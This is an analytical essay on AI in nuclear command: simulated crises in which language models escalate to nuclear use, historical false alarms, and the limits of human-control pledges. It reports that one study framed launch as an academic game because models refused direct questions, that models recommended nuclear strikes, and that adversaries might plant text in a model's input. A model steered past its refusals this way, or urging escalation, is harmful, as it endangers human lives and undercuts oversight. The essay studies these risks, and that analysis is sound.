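In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts League and Dawson (2026) describe a small experiment with a very different result from Payne's. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

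They ran each version only a few times, and their setup, unlike Payne's, had no fixed goals at first and no menu of moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the result suggests that Payne's prompts were important. Payne told the simulated leaders that backing down would make allies defect, that an opportunity might never return or that defeat would destroy their nation. Under the rules, whoever escalated less then lost territory, so a player trying to win had little reason to make concessions.

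Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had steered the models, and replied that Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini behaved very differently in the same setting and kept their styles whichever side they played. This shows that the prompts did not determine everything, but they could still have pushed all three models towards escalation while leaving the differences between them intact. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only the goals and the menu of actions, which would test the objection much better than another tournament.

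The models may also treat the crisis as a game. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model's answers in a game are poor evidence of what it would tell a real government. Jensen and colleagues instead told the models they were advisers on nuclear decisions and named real countries. The models refused only six times in about 380,000 answers and almost never recommended nuclear use. This fits the idea that a game makes models more aggressive, although the two tests differ in many other ways. A model may still treat a multiple-choice question as a test.

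### Players, advisers and people

Payne's models played leaders, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Payne acknowledged this difference, telling Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but strategists already use models for advice that shapes their discussions. Touchent's models were advisers, and most of them still launched in nearly every run, so an advisory role doesn't make a model cautious.

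A leader can also reject advice, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. The danger posed by a model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five depends largely on whether people question it. None of these experiments measured what people did with the recommendations, and studies of military users in other settings found that some distrusted good advice while others followed bad advice.

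Human players also escalate. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether a model is more aggressive than a human adviser. The 2024 comparison with 214 experts can't settle this either, because nobody in that game could use nuclear weapons. People in wargames also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson think that games push players towards action. They argue that researchers should judge AI against human play instead of perfection. Researchers can find suitable players, since the wargames in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used people with at least ten years of national security experience.

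The relevant comparison is between experts and models given the same game. Real leaders have avoided nuclear war for eighty years, but that record is a poor comparison for a set of games with 95% nuclear use because it comes from real crises, in which leaders felt real fear. Payne also points out that it contains few severe tests. Shrivastava and colleagues cite Emery (2021), who found that computer-assisted wargaming led to more rational play but also to more nuclear use, which should worry anyone adding machines to human games.

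Even if a model were no more aggressive than an average expert, using it in many offices could reduce the variety of advice, because they would all get the same model's biases instead of the varied biases of different experts. League and Dawson make the same point about research, noting that running a model a thousand times measures its bias very precisely but doesn't remove it.

### Ranking options and summarising a crisis

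The benchmark is the best evidence about a model that ranks options. A staff officer who asks such a model only once can't see that the next run might reverse its answer. Asking five times and showing all the answers would reveal much of this instability with little extra effort, but it would not reveal a bias that appears every time. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

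The effect of added sentences could be a particular problem in a real crisis, because briefing papers are full of other people's opinions. If the prompt includes a general's memo arguing for a nuclear strike, the model may be more likely to recommend a nuclear option. A leader could then take the model's answer as independent support for the general. Staff could check for this influence by running the prompt again without the recommendations. An enemy might also try to influence the model by planting text in its input.

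The options offered to the models also matter. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no way to ask for more information, consult allies or make a conditional offer. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine several measures. With submarines, waiting is often sensible, because a hidden boat can retaliate later and a leader doesn't have to fire before an attack arrives. A ranking of options that omits waiting therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of having an SSBN.

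The evidence about summaries is much weaker, since none of these tests had a model condense conflicting reports for someone else. The closest evidence is the assessment and forecast that Payne's models wrote before each move. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. That margin is wide, since 50 points separate a border incursion from all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low by 200 points or more 11% of the time. In one game, Gemini's assessment mentioned that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat and was wrong. A summary can similarly include the decisive warning and still lead the reader to the wrong conclusion.

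The simulated accidents are also relevant to submarines. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. In Payne's examples, the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. That was reasonable in the games, where most nuclear-level moves were deliberate, but the same assumption would be dangerous in a model summarising the loss of an SSBN. A boat can sink because of a fire or a collision, and a boat on patrol is silent even when nothing is wrong.

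Researchers could test this fairly easily by having a model summarize three versions of the same reports that differ only in the submarine's fate: an enemy sank it, an accident sank it, or it failed to appear when expected. Experienced officers would read either the summary or the original reports and then choose what to do, with waiting as an option. If, when the cause was unknown, officers who read the summary blamed the enemy more often than those who read the reports, the summary would have made the crisis more dangerous without recommending any action.

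## Past accidents and false alarms

Unlike simulated crises, real ones can't be rerun, and the people involved may keep them secret for decades. In a few cases, enough has become public to compare what the equipment showed with what crews and commanders believed. None of these cases involved machine learning, so any lesson for today's decision aids rests on analogy.

### A submarine out of contact

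In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft cornered one of them, B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. The Americans dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface, but they felt like an attack to the crew.

Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio-intercept team, described the scene in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The compartments reached 45 to 50°C, and officers fainted in the foul air. Sonar operators counted 14 ships following the submarine. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After about four hours and one especially strong explosion, he ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted two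 officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came later, when B-59 had already surfaced (National Security Archive, 2022). In his account, aircraft were flying 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing, and Savitsky mistook this aggressive signalling for an attack. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

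Ketov was not aboard B-59. Arkhipov was, but in his only public account he left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. According to Peace News, a peace-movement newspaper, two other officers from the boat agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order while the boat was submerged. In the best-known version, three officers had to consent and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) retells this version but warns that the details are controversial. Neither Orlov, who describes a consultation, nor Ketov, who describes an interrupted order, mentions a vote.

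If Orlov is right, a classifier trained on recordings of practice charges might have calmed the captain by identifying them. It would have made no difference if Ketov is right that the captain was reacting to what he saw from the tower. Software that estimated whether war had begun could have made things worse, because its evidence would have been explosions, hostile aircraft and silence from Moscow, all of which were consistent with war. It could not have supplied the missing message. Better American tracking software would have helped the ships corner B-59 sooner, but it would not have revealed what was in the submarine's torpedo tubes.

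An American SSBN crew in the same position today could not launch its missiles without the combination that comes with the order. The case is more relevant to a British captain, who might have to judge from radio silence whether the state still exists.

### False attacks on warning screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes a memo in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed none. Officers at two other command posts noticed contradictions within a minute, and in less than six minutes a conference of commanders judged the alarm false. By then NORAD had scrambled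 fighters, and the President's airborne command post had taken off without him.

The warning system's design let the officers make this comparison. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, explain that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor while radars track the missile itself. The sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so an error in NORAD's processing left the direct feed intact.

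After NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow got onto the live display. NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers, and it later installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

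Accounts also differ on the response to the alarm. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. The Archive dates a 3 a.m. call to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to this incident, while Kimball dates it to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater write that the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits Kimball's date well.

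The June alarm came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in which the number of attacking missiles was zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Staff soon concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the reported attack differed between command posts.

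In a third false alarm, on 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported with high confidence that a single submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast, as Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The duty officer considered alerting the defence secretary but held back when no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object now seemed a less likely cause, and that the software should have recognised such an object anyway. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body.

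A simple program that compared the processed display with the direct feeds could have flagged the November and June errors immediately. A machine-learning classifier might have done worse in November. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the classifier on simulated ones. NORAD's test scenario was also a simulated attack, so the classifier might have labeled it a real attack with high confidence. An aid that merged every feed into one estimate could also have hidden the disagreement that exposed the error.

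Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system near Moscow reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. Satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles, and a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought five missiles were far too few for an American first strike. Radar showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He put the odds of a real attack at about even but reported a false alarm.

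It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. RFE/RL writes that he had orders to pass the warning to his superiors and did not. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that the alert went up automatically through several higher command centres, and that leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, recalled instead that the leadership was so afraid of a surprise attack that it might have struck first. Podvig's account of the procedure is more specific, but written procedure can't establish what frightened leaders would have done.

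A modern image classifier might well have rejected the reflections, but the Soviet designers had also written software to do this, and it failed on an unusual case. Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, did not come from the satellite data. An aid would need to consider the number of missiles and the empty radar screens to reach the same conclusion. A language model that was also given that month's intelligence might have rated a real attack as more likely, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier and tension was high. Petrov would also have had less reason to doubt a more reliable system.

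### Shooting at the wrong aircraft

Unlike the warning staff, air-defence crews have mistaken false alarms for attacks. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain fired in what he believed was self-defence.

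The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off only seven minutes earlier from an airfield that fighters also used. US Navy investigators largely blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. Iran rejected the American account of an innocent mistake. Other critics faulted the equipment, whose large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft, so a sailor who used the old number could have read out the wrong plane's altitude.

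A decision aid might have saved the airliner by showing in one place that the aircraft was climbing, transmitting a civilian code and flying near an airline route. But the crew already had correct data and believed one another instead, so they would have had to trust the aid despite the same expectation of an attack.

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The operators had the final decision on whether to fire, but they believed the system. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

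That explanation may put too much of the blame on the operators. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also faulted the system's rules for classifying missiles, the battery crew's training and the aircraft's identification equipment. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their display showed a missile diving at them, and with so little other information they had few grounds to doubt it. More time or a link to another radar would probably have helped them more than an instruction to be sceptical.

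A modern classifier might tell an aircraft from a missile more reliably than the Patriot's rules did, but it would still make some errors. Horowitz and colleagues note that Patriot operators now train on scenarios like the 2003 shootings. A submarine crew whose software reported an incoming torpedo would need similar training, because it would also have very little time and no one outside to ask.

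### Two submarines that failed to detect each other

In February 2009 the British SSBN HMS *Vanguard* and the French SSBN *Le Triomphant* collided at low speed in the Atlantic. Both returned to port under their own power, and neither navy reported injuries. The French Navy at first thought its submarine had hit a drifting container, so the crew apparently did not recognise the other boat even after striking it.

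Neither government has published its sonar recordings, so outsiders can't tell whether the sonars picked up nothing or the operators dismissed a faint sound. Software could have helped only in the second case.

It is also unclear why the two boats were in the same place. If one British and one French submarine always moved at random at 4 knots through the same million square kilometres, at any depth within a 200-metre band, they would collide about once in 500 years. If they shared only 100,000 square kilometres, they would collide about once in 50 years. Both navies had kept up patrols for more than 35 years by 2009, so the collision is consistent with their favouring the same fairly small areas, though it could also have been very bad luck.

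Route-planning software could make collisions between submarines more likely. Two navies that gave similar programs the same data on depth, temperature and shipping might get the same answer about where to hide, and anyone hunting their submarines could run the same calculation. A planner that chose at random among many good areas would reduce both risks. Allies could go further, without AI, by telling each other which waters to avoid, but they would have to share some of their most closely guarded information.

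### What so few cases can show

These incidents are known because people survived to describe them, governments released documents, or the damage was impossible to hide. B-59's commanders left the torpedo out of a draft report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Routine successes are even less visible, so a list of famous accidents can't show how often people catch or miss a machine's errors.

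The American warning system is a partial exception, because Hart and Goldwater published counts. From January 1979 to June 1980, staff held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. They called the next, more senior type of conference four times, including once for real Soviet submarine missiles fired in training. They never called the final type, which would have brought in the President. Even if all 147 cases were independent and equally hard, a record without a disastrous mistake would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. Most of the conferences also took place in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

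Hart and Goldwater also worried that staff still searching for the source of false data might not have recognised a real attack that followed it. An enemy able to trigger false alarms could exploit that confusion.

The warning staff had several minutes and a separate source of data, while the Patriot crew had about a minute and little outside information. That difference probably mattered, but it was not the only one. A Patriot operator who waited might have died, whereas the warning staff could take precautions, such as starting bomber engines, without firing anything.

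Older software also tended to fail in ways that people could recognise. In the false alarm of June 1980, the missile counts changed at random and differed between command posts. A false alarm from a machine-learning model could look as orderly as a real attack, and a language model asked to summarise the 1980 data might have turned the contradictions into one plausible account.

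## Expert analysis of AI in the chain of command

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare processed displays with raw sensor data. If AI enters nuclear command, their successors may find that comparison harder. Outsiders can't test the software, and officials who know it mostly can't describe it, so the public evidence is largely expert judgement.

### Three sets of workshops

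*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), written at the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, is the most structured of these studies. The researchers catalogued how the United States, Russia and China already used AI in nuclear operations, then devised hypothetical AI-equipped nuclear forces for all three around 2035. At two day-long workshops, experts from universities, think tanks and government discussed how those forces might interact in a crisis. The project ran from October 2021 to February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it is much more useful on narrow software than on language models.

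The Federation of American Scientists brought 30 people together for a day in February 2025, including officials, congressional staff, academics and funders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, paid for the event. Panels discussed what counts as AI, where it might be risky and how people respond to machines, and two academics led a discussion of China. The Federation's summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), records several disagreements without attributing them.

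In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a workshop on how new AI could change deterrence over the next five years. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is the primer that participants received. It explains the types of software and deliberately leaves out artificial general intelligence, but it doesn't report the participants' conclusions.

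Workshop participants can identify ways a system could fail, but they can't measure how often it will. The federation's workshop was also unclassified, so nobody there could settle a dispute by describing a secret system.

Experts disagree on whether AI is already part of nuclear command. The federation's participants broadly agreed that it is, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan, the retired general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. They are probably defining AI differently. The federation counts "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules people wrote, and Mishra and Reiner likewise describe missile-warning software as rule-based AI. By that standard, the Soviet program that failed to filter out sunlit clouds in 1983 might count. Shanahan seems to mean newer systems that learn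 from data.

Experts have proposed some use of AI, or imagined one, at every link in the chain:

| Link | Possible use of AI | Claimed benefit | Feared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combining data from many sensors | Clearer and earlier warning | A broken connection looks like an attack |
| Assessment | Finding patterns and predicting an enemy's moves | Staff notice signs they would have missed | One model's error feeds the next model |
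| Advice | Reporting the state of forces and drafting options | Options within minutes | A leader decides faster on worse information |
| Message path | Choosing the fastest and safest route | The order crosses a damaged network | The order goes astray |
| Authentication | Verifying identities and signals | Staff catch forgeries and intruders | The crew accepts a forgery or rejects a real order |
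| Execution | Predicting breakdowns and guiding missiles | Weapons work when a leader orders their use | A strike fails, or a launch occurs without authority |

### Warning and assessment

American early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track missiles. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that newer AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. The existing Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD. According to Mishra and Reiner, the data previously sat in separate systems, so operators couldn't see the whole picture. Combining the data is an improvement as long as operators can still open the separate feeds when the combined picture looks wrong.

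The Federation of American Scientists has published two different views of the risk. Its workshop summary lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, alongside maintenance. But *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo by a federation fellow, says that AI in early warning brings "significantly higher stakes". The workshop participants were thinking of rule-based programs that merge data, while the fellow was worried about generative models that present false content confidently.

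Workshop participants were also less worried about AI output that people had time to check, which is a better test of risk than the type of software. A missile warning may leave only minutes for checking, so early warning is a high-risk use even for simple software. The memo's ranking therefore seems right.

McDonnell and colleagues give an example of how warning software could fail. A headquarters loses contact with several sensors at once, which could mean a technical fault or an attack. The software, trained to give warning, classifies the loss as an attack, and a leader escalates. Such software is hard to train well because crises and wars are rare and each is different, so most of the available data comes from peacetime.

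The same problem affects software that interprets an enemy's actions. A model trained in peacetime might learn that a massive cyberattack could justify nuclear retaliation. In a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy who switched from missiles to cyberattacks might be trying to de-escalate, and advice to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be terrible.

Models can also pass errors to one another. In another CNA example, one program overestimates the significance of routine changes in an enemy's force movements, and a second includes that output in a strategic warning for leaders. A navy might send three SSBNs to sea in a week because two had finished repairs late. The first program would flag this as unusual, and the second might present it as a sign of coming war without mentioning the late repairs.

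Some claims about monitoring submarines are overstated. Mishra and Reiner write that computer vision provides real-time monitoring of nuclear submarines from satellite and other imagery. But satellite photographs can capture only boats that are in port or on the surface. A photograph of an empty pier shows that a boat has left, but not where it went.

### Advice to the leader

In November 2024, Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said he wanted to be able to offer a president options after a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He had in mind software that handles intelligence reports and tracks the state of American forces, and said the command would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*.

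Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, went further in describing current use, saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball argues that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Officers could spend weeks examining a war plan they wrote themselves, but a president might receive an AI-drafted option that nobody had examined for more than a few minutes.

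Whether faster staff work gives a leader more time to think depends on how people use the time it saves. If a leader has 30 minutes and the staff need 5 to prepare options instead of 20, the time left for thinking rises from 10 minutes to 25. Some of the federation's participants thought the extra time would help. Others feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision time among AI's possible benefits and shorter decision time among its risks.

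The federation recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine. An SSBN that can retaliate later already gives a leader time, so the argument for speed is much stronger for missiles in silos. British submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire, so cutting two hours from planning would make little difference in peacetime.

Workshop participants also disagreed about how leaders would treat the advice. Some expected national leaders, who tend to be older, to distrust AI. Others said leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do, in which case studies of junior officers could understate the danger among national leaders. Participants also disagreed about bias. Some thought AI could balance a staff's prejudices with facts, while others expected people to trust it too much and lose their own skills.

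### Choosing a path for the order

Ty Neuman, a US Air Force general, made the clearest public case for using AI to choose a message's route. He spoke at a 2025 conference for Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates bombers and land-based missiles, not submarines. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Cotton also saw value in AI for secure nuclear communications, so the general idea also had support at Strategic Command.

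In Neuman's account, signals in a future network will go "in 100 different directions", and an enemy will have compromised some of the paths. Neuman argues that a human operator won't be able to tell which, so AI should find the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker to the weapon. This is plausible for a large digital network that is rapidly losing parts.

For a submarine, it may be better to send the order by every available path. If five paths each have a 50% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

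1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Sending an order over every available path would work better than relying on a program that chose a single path and was right 90% of the time. Using every path takes up scarce capacity and gives an enemy more chances to notice the traffic, but good encryption stops an enemy on a compromised path from reading the order or changing it undetected. AI might be more useful before a crisis, when engineers would have time to check its findings, such as that five supposedly independent paths all run through the same relay station.

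Routing software also has a problem peculiar to submarines. An ordinary network detects a failed path when no receipt comes back, but an SSBN on patrol never sends one. Software could confirm that an order had reached the shore transmitter, and perhaps a test receiver on land, but not that the submarine had received it. It also cannot make very low frequency radio reach any deeper underwater.

Neuman insisted on keeping a human in the loop because nobody can trust a program's output if its data may be corrupt. That is hard to reconcile with the argument for using AI, that people can't judge the paths themselves. A person can check the order before it is sent and test the software in drills, but during an attack an operator would probably have to accept the program's choice.

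### Authentication and execution

The federation's summary lists verifying identities and signals as a possible use of AI. AI would be a poor way to authenticate the order itself, because a code can be checked exactly, without an estimate. A random code of ten letters and digits has about 3.7 quadrillion possible values, so a forger with one guess has practically no chance. A model that accepted only one forgery in a million would be an excellent classifier, but it would accept forgeries billions of times more often than a code check would.

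Protecting the network around the code could be a more sensible use of AI. Ryan Rose, a Space Force colonel who spoke alongside Neuman, suggested using it to analyse trends in cybersecurity data and predict equipment failures. A false alarm might send a technician to inspect a working transmitter, which is tolerable. The federation's participants also saw maintenance as a low-risk use.

McDonnell and colleagues worry about failed strikes as well as unauthorised ones at the point of launch. They imagine a missile whose software learned to avoid the target's peacetime defences and can't cope with its wartime ones. A failed nuclear strike would show the target that the attacker was willing but unable to destroy it. The target would then have a strong incentive to attack the attacker's nuclear forces before a second attempt.

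Their most alarming example involves two programs. One passes launch authority to the most senior surviving official who can still reach the forces, and the other sends launch orders automatically. If the first chose the wrong person, the second could spread an unauthorised order before anyone stopped it. On an SSBN, the crew's checks might not catch the error, since the order could carry the correct codes.

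No official on Neuman's panel proposed anything like this, and Andrew Gebara, another Air Force general, said the human making the decision would always be the President. The federation notes, however, that some analysts favour delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.

### False orders and false information

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes two safeguards usually grouped under "command and control". Integrity of command ensures that forces obey only genuine orders, mainly through cryptography. Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges writes about future AI-run armies but takes both ideas from nuclear command.

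Leaders have good reason to support integrity, because it protects their authority from impostors. Soundness limits that authority, so they often resist it. The American system fits this pattern, since it has elaborate codes but lets the President order a launch without anyone's agreement. The argument between Gower and Forsyth over the captain's judgement was also about soundness, since Forsyth wanted the captain to be able to refuse a genuine order.

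Deceiving a leader is in some ways easier than forging an order, because a forger has to get every character of a code right and a failed attempt alerts the crew. An enemy trying to deceive a leader only has to make an attack seem more likely, can try many times, and may never be caught. Shanahan warns that an enemy could fake audio or video of political and military leaders, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning signs, public opinion and a military's internal messages.

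Someone who feeds a leader false information does not directly control the outcome, because they still have to persuade the leader, who may be sceptical or simply terrified of starting a nuclear war. A forged order that passed every check would go straight to a crew trained to carry it out. The leader's decision is therefore a real safeguard against false information, and a stronger one when the leader can safely wait.

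Strategic Command takes attacks on information seriously. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that its commander, Correll, thinks controlling information may matter as much as controlling territory. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also called for protecting the integrity of the information used to make operational decisions.

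Governments could extend authentication from orders to information. A digital signature on each sonar report would defeat many fakes. But a false report would still carry a valid signature if the sonar picked up an enemy decoy or a model misinterpreted the recording.

### A crew that cannot ask

An SSBN crew is hard to deceive with a fake video because the radio channel at patrol depth is too slow to receive one. But the slow channel also makes the crew depend on whoever writes the messages ashore. On a channel that carried 50 bits a second, at 8 bits per character, a 5,000-word intelligence report would take about 80 minutes to send and a 300-word summary about five. Staff who have to cut a report that much may well use a language model to do it.

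Shortening a message often removes expressions of doubt first. "Two analysts think the contact was a submarine, and one thinks it was a trawler" can become "probable submarine", which is shorter and still defensible. Unlike a commander ashore, a submarine captain can't ask what "probable" means without transmitting and risking discovery. The safest rule would be to have a person check every AI-written summary against the original before sending it, which is feasible because the submarine receives so little text.

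The crew can't question a launch order, and a cancellation may arrive too late, so someone has to catch errors in the information behind it before it goes out. An extra hour of checking at that stage is far more useful than any amount of care on board.

CNA's example of the lost sensors would be worse for a British captain who had to judge from radio silence whether the state still existed, with nobody ashore to consult.

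Software would be a poor guide to whether a submarine's loss of contact means the British state has been destroyed. If developers trained it on real patrols, every silence in the data would have ended with contact restored, so it would treat all silence as harmless. If they trained it on simulated wars, it would reproduce whatever the programmers assumed about the end of the British state. An enemy could also cause the silence by jamming or destroying transmitters, and authentication can't help because there is no message to authenticate.

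### Promises of human control

The broadest official promise came in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, in which the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. By the federation's count in 2025, all of the five major nuclear powers except Russia had made such statements.

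The commitments cover different parts of the chain:

| Commitment | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Does not mention AI |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, assessment and advice |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, Section 1638 | Weapon systems, validation of orders and human action in execution | Warning, assessment and advice |
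| US Strategic Command statement, 2025 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions | Does not define what that person must do |

None of these is a treaty. Section 1638 is American law, but it states a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards and sets no test for when a system would do so. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the federation, Hays (2026) treats the section and the Strategic Command statement as signs of growing attention to AI. Hays also notes that several organisations still share responsibility for modernising NC3, which makes it harder to apply any rule consistently.

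Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI called for human control to extend to actions that inform nuclear decisions. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Governments find it easier to promise that AI won't launch nuclear weapons than to limit the software their intelligence staff use.

Formal diplomacy produced little in 2026. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February without a replacement, and the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. In September, Shanahan said he hoped a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi might begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). But in November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk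 Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reported that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions.

Perry World House is nevertheless fairly hopeful about an agreement on AI. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for rules to stay useful for years. It also argues that because much AI comes from private companies, the standards for testing it are already partly public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secrets. These arguments are more convincing for shared testing standards than for a ban, because no government can inspect the software in a rival's command post. Participants in the federation's workshop feared that states would assume the worst about one another, such as that a rival had connected its launch system directly to its warning sensors.

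Other proposals would rely less on trust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards with AI in mind, which each could do without a rival's cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

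### When the decision is human but the information is not

A government could keep all these promises and still be misled by software. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1% chance that an enemy has sunk one of the country's SSBNs. Three reports then arrive, each ten times as likely to appear if the sinking happened as if it didn't. If the reports are independent, the odds in favour of a sinking become:

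(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10

That is a probability of about 91%. If all three reports come from staff who used the same model to interpret the same sonar recording, they amount to one report. The odds are then only (1/99) × 10, or about 0.1, and the probability is about 9%.

A leader who doesn't know about the shared model could believe an attack is almost certain when it is unlikely. A human analyst would have signed each report, a human adviser would have presented them, and a human leader would make the decision. This would arguably satisfy even the promise to keep a person "in the loop" for informing the decision. Shanahan considers this danger more consequential than giving AI direct authority over weapons.

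Shanahan proposes that national security leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That would help at first, but if nearly every report soon carried a disclosure, leaders would learn to ignore it. The disclosure would be more useful if it named the model and the original data, so that an adviser could see when three reports relied on the same model and data and were not independent.

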